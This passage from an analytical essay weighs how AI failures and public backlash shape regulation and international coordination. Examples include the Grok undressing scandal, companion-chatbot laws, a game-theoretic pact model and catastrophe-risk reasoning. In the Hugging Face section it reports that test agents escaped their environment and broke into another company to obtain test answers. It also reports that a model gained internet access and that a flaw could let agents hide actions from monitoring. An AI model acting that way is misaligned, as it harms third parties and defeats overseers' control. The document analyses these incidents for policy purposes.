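The scandal over Grok was a focusing event by Birkland's definition. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, its built-in chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), a Hungarian news report. That is nearly 200 images a minute. One victim was Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister.

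X announced restrictions in January. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had opened an investigation. The European Commission and California's attorney general opened their own. The EU also amended its AI Act, the general law on AI passed in 2024. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use in the EU an AI system that makes sexually explicit images of people without their consent (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

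Although the ban came quickly, the European Parliament had already called for action against undressing apps in November 2025, a month before the scandal, according to 444. The ban is also narrow. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that legal nudity is unaffected, and quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the ban's architects, who preferred to "tackle the technology behind it" instead of reprimanding platforms. However, the ban also applies to services without adequate protection against such misuse, and the law firm Taylor Wessing warned that this could include ordinary image generators. If their makers respond by refusing every request for a nude, painters and medical illustrators won't be able to use them for legitimate nudes.

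It is too early to say whether the ban works. On the day it took effect, nine of the EU's ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible, according to a German think tank quoted in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One study cited by 444 counted 181 such sites, with more than 40 million monthly visitors in total. The ban will pass the harm test if it makes such images rarer overall, but it could fail for some victims if it drives users from large companies to anonymous foreign websites that ignore complaints. Traffic to the sites over the next year or two should help show which is happening. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so it can still correct some mistakes.

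So far the case counts against premise 4, because widespread anger led to a specific rule against something hardly anyone defends. That broad agreement may also have made it an unusually easy case. When the public is divided, as it was over the Gemini pictures cited in the order on "woke AI", legislators have to take a side.

### Laws on companion chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT at length. Both families sued, and the cases attracted wide attention. Whatever the courts decide about what caused the deaths, many people felt the chatbots had talked to children in ways no responsible adult would. The laws that followed are therefore a closer test of premise 4 than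 the Italian block is.

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's on 1 January 2026. Both require companies that run these chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis line. In New York, the chatbot must remind users at least every three hours that it isn't human. California requires such reminders, and a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors.

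California also shows that angry voters don't always get the broadest rule proposed. On the day he signed the state's chatbot law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said the bill might amount to a total ban for minors. People who think chatbots are dangerous to children may see the veto as the mistake, since the law he signed lets children form the same attachments with more interruptions.

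Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, have argued that repeatedly reminding lonely users that their AI companion isn't human could deepen their distress. Many of these users already know it, and some confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person. If so, the reminders would fail the harm test for the users the laws are meant to protect, though nobody has yet measured their effect on people at risk of suicide.

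Death statistics will be slow to show whether the laws prevent suicides. In a state with 100 teenage suicides a year, chance alone will often move the total by 10 in either direction, so a law that prevented five deaths a year could go unnoticed for a long time. Researchers might learn more from how often chatbots respond safely to test messages about suicide, and from what happens to users who receive the reminders. The laws do little to stop legislators from passing better ones, and legislators could drop the reminders without changing the crisis procedures.

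### Industry's word for rules it dislikes

None of these AI rules clearly fails a test so far, so the case against hasty AI regulation rests mainly on predictions. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine four popular proposals, under which governments would make AI companies disclose information, register their systems, obtain licences, or submit to audits. They argue that each proposal can miss its aim because the technical methods it needs don't exist or no institution can carry it out. For instance, an auditor can't certify that a model is safe without an agreed way to measure safety.

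Guha and colleagues think licensing might backfire more seriously than the other proposals. An earlier summary of their work, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, notes that a government would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for testing models before release, which would take months or years to set up. In the worst case, licensing would burden small companies and researchers most, impede useful safety research and leave the market to a few rich firms. A rule intended to make AI safer would then fail the harm test. Guha and colleagues recommend designing rules around what is feasible rather than leaving AI alone, but this is harder to do in the weeks after a scandal.

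Such arguments have a long history, and many of them proved wrong. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman described three arguments that opponents had used against nearly every major reform since the French Revolution: that the reform would have the opposite of its intended effect, that it would achieve nothing, or that it would endanger some earlier gain. Opponents used all three against giving workers the vote and against the welfare state. The first is the harm test in the form of a prediction, and the last resembles the lock-in test. Hirschman argued that people make such claims without checking them because the claims are easy and satisfying to make.

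Predictions about the cost of regulation deserve similar suspicion. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000) compared forecasts with results for more than two dozen environmental and safety rules, most of them American. Regulators overestimated the total cost more often than they underestimated it, partly because companies found cheaper ways to comply once they had to.

However, "counterproductive" is not only industry's word. Guha and colleagues are mostly academics, and they worry most about a rule that a leading AI company requested. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful AI systems. Established companies can gain from a rule that keeps out their rivals, so industry's support or opposition is not a reliable sign of whether a rule is good. The three tests are useful because they don't depend on who is complaining,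 but they require evidence that usually arrives years after a rule takes effect. Leibo and colleagues offer no such evidence for the responses they fear.

### When backlash produces too little regulation

Public anger can also fade before anyone acts on it. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how people discover a problem with alarm and demand a solution, then lose interest when they realise how much it would cost them. Kasperson and colleagues also allow for the opposite of amplification, where a serious risk draws little public concern. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes thousands of lung cancer deaths every year but frightens few people.

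Europe's response to ChatGPT followed Downs's pattern. In the spring of 2023, authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened investigations. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that only Italy's investigation led to a final decision about the chatbot's launch, a €15 million fine in November 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land explains that the court found the Italian regulator had lost its authority over the case in February 2024, when the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its European base. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. Italy's emergency block had changed ChatGPT within weeks, but three years of ordinary enforcement produced no lasting penalty.

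A popular new rule can also distract from the weakening of other rules. The amendment that banned undressing tools also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, some until August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed the delay before the scandal, but legislators could point to the ban as proof that they were being tough on AI. Enforcement is also weak. According to UA.News, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had no regulator for the AI Act 15 months after the deadline, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments.

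Premise 4 leaves out this possibility because it covers only bad rules, whereas missing rules might do more to weaken the governance of advanced AI. Public backlash also focuses on harms that people can see. A fake nude of a minister makes headlines, but a model's ability to help design a weapon or its tendency to deceive its testers is much harder to see. If legislators act mainly on scandals, they may closely regulate how chatbots behave in conversation and not address these hidden dangers until one of them causes a disaster.

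## Whether social instability hinders or helps coordinated governance

Premise 5 of the instability argument is that conflict, distrust and bad regulation hinder coordinated governance. Many people who worry about AI expect visible failures to help, because they think governments and companies will cooperate only after something has gone wrong. A single failure could both help and hinder coordination, by making governments want an agreement more but trust each other's promises less.

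### The start-up and free-rider problems

Safety from catastrophic AI is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, even those who did nothing to provide it. Leibo and colleagues see two obstacles to providing it, and think alignment researchers have put too little effort into both. One is the start-up problem, where nobody wants to act unless others will. A government may hold back because it expects its rivals to, or because it disagrees with them about how serious the danger is and who should bear the early costs. The other is the free-rider problem, where a state can enjoy the safety that others provide under a working agreement while its own companies carry on as before.

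The claim that distrust makes both problems worse is a plausible reconstruction. Suppose an American chatbot mocks a religion, a country where most people follow that religion bans the chatbot, and the United States retaliates with tariffs. Each government would then have less reason to expect the other to join an agreement on advanced AI, and more reason to suspect it of cheating if it did join.

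### A pact among ten states

Suppose ten states are each deciding whether to join a pact that restrains dangerous AI development. A state that joins gives up 2 units of benefit, which it can't get back. If at least seven join, every state receives 10 units, whether or not it joined. If fewer join, no state receives anything.

A state's choice affects the outcome only if exactly six of the other nine join. With five or fewer, the pact fails whatever the state does, and with seven or more it succeeds anyway. Joining therefore pays only if

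10 × P(exactly six of the other nine join) > 2,

which means that the probability must exceed 0.2. If each of the others joins independently with probability p, the probability is 84p⁶(1 − p)³, where 84 is the number of ways to choose six states from nine.

| Chance that each other state joins | Chance that exactly six of nine join | Does joining pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.07 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | No |
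| 0.65 | 0.27 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | No |

At 0.5 the state faces the start-up problem. It would be better off if the pact succeeded, even after contributing, but it doubts that enough others will join. At 0.9 it is tempted to free-ride, because the pact will almost certainly succeed without it.

Distrust that lowers p from 0.65 to 0.5 would keep the state out. But a fall from 0.9 to 0.65 would bring it in, because its own contribution would be more likely to matter. In this model, doubt about whether others will join makes the start-up problem worse but can make free-riding less tempting.

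Doubt about whether members will keep their word is more clearly harmful. If the pact needs seven members who comply, and each of the other states has a 0.65 probability of joining and a 0.8 probability of complying once it joins, then each has only a 0.52 probability of doing both. This lowers the probability that exactly six of them do both from 0.27, if every member complied, to 0.18, which is just too low.

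The model assumes that states decide independently, but real governments watch each other. If the United States and China both joined a pact, several of their allies would probably follow. The result also depends heavily on the rule that nobody gets the cost back, whereas many treaties take effect only after enough states have ratified them. If the ten states bore the cost only once seven had joined, at p = 0.5 a state could expect about 2.0 from joining and 0.9 from staying out. That would largely solve the start-up problem, but a state that expected nearly everyone else to join would still do better by staying out.

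### The warning-shot view

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is a failure that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger. On the warning-shot view, such failures make states willing to coordinate by raising the benefit they expect from the pact. If alarm doubles that benefit from 10 to 20, the minimum probability p that justifies joining falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and a state that puts p between those values will now join.

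The view could also fail under the same model. If the incident doubles the pact's benefit but creates so much suspicion that p falls to 0.4, the state stays out. The outcome therefore depends on whether a given failure does more to raise the value of an agreement or to lower confidence in the other parties.

Some people who fear AI catastrophe think warning shots probably wouldn't change much. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, made this argument in 2022, pointing out that the COVID-19 pandemic had not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. In May 2025 the US government did order a pause in federal funding for the riskiest such research, but this was one country's decision and came five years after the pandemic began.

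### The hotline, Chernobyl and a French fuel tax

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to send, translate and deliver. Eight months later their governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and it opened in August 1963. That summer the two governments and Britain also signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

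The hotline between Washington and Moscow is good evidence that bitter rivals can coordinate after a scare, but it was easy to agree on. It was cheap, it needed only two parties, and neither could gain by free-riding because the link was useless unless both maintained it. Limiting the weapons themselves was much harder, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s.

The nuclear accident at Chernobyl led to similar agreements. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. In September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted two conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on assistance in nuclear emergencies. They could move fast partly because the agency had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. States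 didn't adopt a convention on the safety of the power plants themselves until 1994. It relies on members to review one another's reports and sets no penalties for running a dangerous plant.

Chernobyl also destroyed much of Soviet citizens' trust in their government. This loss of trust did not prevent the conventions and may have helped, since Mikhail Gorbachev's government had a reason to show foreigners that it would be more open.

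Neither case involved much open conflict between groups within a society, however. The "yellow vest" protests in France, which began over fuel taxes in late 2018, are a better test of that part of premise 5. In response, the government cancelled a planned rise in a tax meant partly to reduce carbon emissions. France stayed in the Paris climate agreement, but conflict at home led it to contribute less to a stable climate, which is also a public good. The protesters were angry about what the policy cost them, not about a failure of technology. If restraining AI hurts people who already feel badly treated, governments may face similar opposition.

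### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, could find and exploit flaws in software. Without being told to, some of the agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

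According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents wanted the answers to the test they had been given. The agents were active in the company's systems for about two and a half days, and the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed connected to such tests. Whether or not this counts as loss of control, it fits the definition of a warning shot well, and OpenAI used that term in its account of 26 August.

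Dempsey writes in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that reports of similar behaviour by other companies' systems followed, and that one account put the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. He describes the resulting lawsuits, investigations and proposed rules as a "policy and regulatory whirlwind". This is strong evidence that visible failures get governments to act, but the dozens of authorities involved acted separately rather than in coordination.

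### How companies and governments responded

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of its rival Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. One might hope for coordination to start this way, with one company moving first and a competitor following. However, a company gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down.

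In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had already asked for help with the harder task. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In the model of the pact, such common knowledge would raise p, because each party would learn that the others were also willing. But the signatories give the approach of automated AI research as their reason and don't mention the break-in, so there is little reason to think the break-in prompted the statement.

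The US government reacted less consistently. A Senate subcommittee wrote to Altman on 9 September to ask about the breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Less than a week later, President Donald Trump dismissed calls for guardrails on AI and said the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported, however, that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach.

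On 29 September, despite his remarks about guardrails, Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. At the signing, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. The companies had a commercial reason to fear a loss of trust, and that fear seems to have made them more willing to sign a common document. This is the opposite of what premise 5 predicts.

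Talks between the United States and China moved forward at about the same time. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes discussions of AI during trade negotiations in September. Days later, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to start a regular dialogue by November about "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The break-in may have made these agreements more urgent, but they were also part of a wider effort to improve relations and trade, so the two governments might have reached them anyway.

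### What had held by December

On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another of its research models gained limited access to the internet during training. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models until 1 October, which was its most dramatic measure and one of its shortest. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed.

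Outsiders could confirm only part of this. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, report finding several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this. The review is evidence of progress, since few companies would once have let outsiders look for such flaws, but it also shows why announcing a repair does not establish that a system is safe.

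The accord still existed in December, but its first deadlines hadn't arrived. Officials met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models by 31 December, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies promised only to "aim" to have an independent committee of each board meet by the January date. A company could meet all these deadlines and still give its auditor too little access to find anything, so meeting them is better evidence that a company is taking part than that it is being careful.

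Anthropic took a more expensive step on 30 November, when Amodei announced in a second essay that it would delay the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic was using the time to strengthen its safeguards. He also said that voluntary steps wouldn't be enough and that only legislation could make every company comply. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the five principles Amodei wants in such legislation, including independent testing and a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for limits. By December, two fierce competitors were publicly asking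 for rules that would bind them both, but Congress had not passed any.

California's attorney general instead sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he wants a court to require better monitoring and secure testing environments. According to IBTimes UK, his complaint refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, though no court has tested this claim. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, so a court order to change its practices would matter far more.

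The understanding between the United States and China also survived, but it remained vague. On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two sides would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions by AI and to rule out autonomy in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026) reported that Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate so that AI always stays under human control.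 But when an interviewer asked Trump what minimal safeguards he and Xi both favoured, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to a Romanian report, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*.

Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes analysts who expect China to respond in kind to further restrictions. The two governments were building a channel for emergencies while trying to limit each other's progress, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did after 1962.

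### How far these events test premise 5

The events of 2026 support the warning-shot view in one respect. Within about ten weeks of the break-in, rival companies accepted common commitments and rival governments agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. Nothing in these events suggests that the failure itself made either group less willing to cooperate.

However, the break-in was a security breach rather than a cultural offence, and it did not divide the public because hardly anybody thought the agents had behaved well. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so no government had reason to treat the intrusion as a foreign attack. Premise 5 is about what happens when failures lead to conflict and distrust, and the break-in caused little of either between the parties that later had to agree.

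The distrust that did limit cooperation mostly had other causes. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is a worry about China gaining an advantage. The chip controls reflect the same rivalry. That rivalry would probably exist even if chatbots always behaved appropriately for the context, so preventing context-inappropriate behaviour might do little to bring the two governments together. This is a serious weakness in premise 5, because social instability could hinder coordination without being an important reason why coordination fails.

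Domestic conflict might still add to the rivalry. Foreign governments have to judge whether a leader can keep his promises, and their judgment depends partly on politics in his own country. After the Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November, one analyst told CNA that Trump had less room to keep his promises to China. An election is a normal way to settle disputes, but violent unrest would raise the same doubt more strongly. Domestic disputes can also increase suspicion of a foreign rival, as when Kevin O'Leary linked opponents of his Utah data centre to China.

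### How many states need to cooperate

Premise 5 also matters less if safety does not require an agreement between states. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down alone without necessarily losing its lead. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. When American companies slow down or hold back new models, Chinese companies have less to copy, so these free riders slow down too.

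Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks this would not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would require slowing development for many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious. Amodei considers such a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

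The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. If a few months would suffice, the United States might manage without an international pact, and the problem of getting one started would hardly arise. If it would take a decade, distrust between states could be decisive. Even a slowdown of a few months would require American companies to obey a common rule, and angry voters could either help Congress pass one or make it impossible.

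How much trust an agreement needs also depends on how easily others can check compliance. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between uses such as serving customers and developing more capable models. An independent auditor would verify the figures. They roughly estimate that capping the share used to develop more capable models at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration of AI progress by a year. They think that year should be used to set up a more lasting arrangement. A rival might still refuse to admit the auditor, especially if it distrusts the other side. But once the auditor is in place, companies no longer have to rely on a competitor's own account of how it uses its computing power.

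### When each view would hold

The warning-shot view is most likely to hold when a failure frightens all the parties for the same reason, an easy remedy is available, and nobody gains much by cheating. Emergency hotlines and promises to report accidents meet these conditions, which is probably why states agreed on them so soon after the Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl, and why the United States and China chose an alert channel in 2026. Advanced AI may require the parties to give up large benefits for years, and none of these examples shows that a scare can produce such restraint.

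Premise 5 is more likely to hold when people disagree about whether anything went wrong, or when one side can blame the other. If a chatbot insulted a religion, for example, one country might demand a ban while another defended the chatbot's freedom to offend. The dispute would affect governance most if the countries were already negotiating a demanding agreement and had no good way to check compliance. If they trusted each other and had inspectors, the same insult would probably lead to little more than a diplomatic complaint.

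A security breach could also divide states if it crossed a border between rivals. If AI agents being tested at a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's computers, Chinese officials might truthfully say that nobody had ordered it, but many Americans would suspect a deliberate attack. An alert channel could help if China used it at once and American officials believed the message. If they didn't believe it, an incident much like the one at Hugging Face might end the talks on AI instead of hastening them.

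## How social conflict could contribute to a catastrophe

Premise 6 of the instability argument, that weaker coordination or the conflict itself makes a catastrophe more likely, combines two claims that need different evidence. In the risk-factor version, conflict raises the chance of some other catastrophe. For example, months of riots over AI might keep a government too busy to inspect laboratories, and terrorists might then release a virus that an inspection would have found. In the direct version, the conflict itself is the catastrophe, for example if riots grow into a civil war that kills millions.

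Leibo and colleagues seem to have both in mind, since they want to prevent violence and to protect the "stable societal conditions" that they think the careful development of advanced AI requires. Lists of catastrophic hazards usually leave out social conflict. For example, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, assessed six hazards for the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency: AI, asteroids and comets, abrupt climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The omission makes sense if conflict is a risk factor, because it would then make several of the six hazards more likely rather than being a seventh.

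### Conflict as a risk factor

The philosopher Toby Ord took the idea of an existential risk factor from public health, and set it out in *The Precipice* (2020). Health researchers count deaths by disease, but they also estimate how many deaths would be avoided if nobody smoked, since smoking contributes to several diseases. Ord similarly asks how much existential risk would disappear without a given factor, and his main example is war between great powers. He puts the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and thinks that eliminating the danger of such a war might reduce that risk by as much as a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points. These are personal judgements, but they let him compare a risk factor with a single hazard such as asteroids.

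The same reasoning works for catastrophes that are not existential. Let I be serious instability and C a catastrophe within some period. Then

P(C) = P(C given not I) + P(I) × [P(C given I) − P(C given not I)],

and the last term is the risk that instability adds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that instability has a probability of 0.4, and that a catastrophe has a probability of 0.06 with instability and 0.04 without it. Instability then adds 0.4 × 0.02, or 0.8 percentage points, and the total risk is 4.8 per cent.

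If the 0.06 were 0.03 instead, instability would reduce the total risk from 4 per cent to 3.6 per cent, and preventing it would make a catastrophe more likely. The figure could be that low if unrest frightens governments into restraining dangerous AI, as in the warning-shot view. The risk-factor version therefore depends on the sign of the difference in brackets, which nobody has measured.

Whether conflict raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe may also depend on how severe it is. Ord allows that some variables raise existential risk over part of their range and lower it over another part. Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe is 4 per cent in calm times, 3 per cent with moderate conflict, because protests alert legislators, and 8 per cent with severe conflict. If there is a 60 per cent chance of calm, a 30 per cent chance of moderate conflict and a 10 per cent chance of severe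 conflict, the total risk is 4.1 per cent. This is close to the 4 per cent risk if calm were certain, even though severe conflict doubles the danger. On these invented figures, a policy that prevented only severe conflict would reduce the risk much more than one that suppressed protest in general.

Applying the formula to AI raises two further difficulties. The first is that societies have many sources of conflict besides AI. If context-inappropriate behaviour by AI systems raised the chance of serious instability from 0.35 to 0.4, it would account for only 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1 percentage points, of the 4.8 per cent.

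The other difficulty is that instability and catastrophe could go together without one causing the other. Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Fast progress throws many people out of work, so the chance of serious instability is 60 per cent after fast progress and 20 per cent after slow progress. Fast progress also produces more dangerous systems, so the chance of a catastrophe is 7.2 per cent after fast progress and 2.4 per cent after slow progress, whether or not there is instability. Overall, the risk of catastrophe would be 6 per cent with instability and 4 per cent without it, as in the first example. But preventing the instability would not reduce the risk, because the difference comes entirely from the speed of progress. To support premise 6, the probabilities in the formula have to describe what would happen if someone prevented the instability and changed nothing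 else.

### Harm without a culprit

Conflict can raise the risk of a catastrophe even if nobody misuses AI and no AI system malfunctions at the time. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe call such risks structural. They argue that analysts usually sort the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, and so look only at the last step before the harm. They suggest also looking at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

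Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the European railway system before the First World War as a historical example. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise its whole army quickly or not at all. On one account, this put pressure on governments to act before they knew what their neighbours intended, even though the railways worked as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also consider nuclear deterrence, which relies on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it easier to find an enemy's submarines and missiles, a government that wanted only to defend itself might feel it had to fire first in a crisis. AI would then have made nuclear war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

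Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an accident. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough for its emergency brake to have prevented the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that sensitive braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. Their new chief executive was reportedly considering closing the project at the time.

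Social conflict could add to such pressures. For example, a president might face a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival after months of riots over AI that chatbots helped to start. Backing down might lose the president what little support remains, which would make escalation more tempting. If the president decided to fire, the chatbots would have played no part in that decision.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. The comparison supports the risk-factor version, but it also suggests a limit to what better-behaved AI systems could achieve. If jobs, inequality and rivalry between states account for most of the danger, removing one insulting chatbot will leave nearly all of it in place. Structural claims are also hard to test. A century after the First World War, historians and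 political scientists still disagree about how much the railways contributed to the war.

### Collapse through accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the most detailed account of how smaller harms from AI might add up to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, in which a sudden, enormous event is usually caused by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

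She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040, by which time five problems have been growing for years:

- **Manipulation:** propaganda that AI systems tailor to each person has made sensible public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity:** criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell real messages from fakes.
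- **Surveillance and lost trust:** democracies and dictatorships alike watch their citizens, who censor themselves.
- **Economic disruption:** automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
- **Lost rights:** constant data collection has eroded privacy and exposed people to discriminatory profiling.

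In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Financial markets, already weakened by AI-driven manipulation, collapse, and people riot. Years of propaganda have made them distrust one another, so order is harder to restore. Small errors in the AI systems that support hospitals and communications become serious failures. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to mount an effective global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

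Kasirzadeh bases her argument for taking this seriously on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others, feedback amplifies it, and past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. When one power station fails, for example, the extra load can knock out its neighbours. She treats the economy, politics and the military as parts of one global system, and argues that each disruption leaves it less able to correct the next. An assessor who examined the five problems separately might therefore judge each one survivable and miss the danger they pose together.

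In her scenario, social conflict is partly a result of the collapse and partly a cause of it. The riots begin only after the blackout, but the earlier loss of trust helps turn the blackout into a breakdown of order. Social conflict would act as a risk factor in this way, because the same attack would do more damage in a divided society than in a united one.

However, few of her five problems begin with an AI system breaking the norms of its setting. Criminals, propagandists and governments use AI deliberately, and companies automate jobs because it is profitable. The scenario therefore supports premise 6 more than the instability argument as a whole. It is also a thought experiment, which describes a possible route to collapse without assigning a probability to any step. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how the different feedback loops would interact, and recommends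 simulations and monitoring for signs that society is near a threshold. Until someone finds such a threshold, the scenario can't be used to estimate how likely collapse is.

### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

The gravest case of the direct version in which critics have blamed an AI-driven system is the violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. After Rohingya militants attacked police posts on 25 August 2017, the army burned villages, raped and killed. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission considered an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative. Hatred of the Rohingya had circulated for years on Facebook, which used machine learning to decide which posts each user saw first and favoured those likely to get a reaction.

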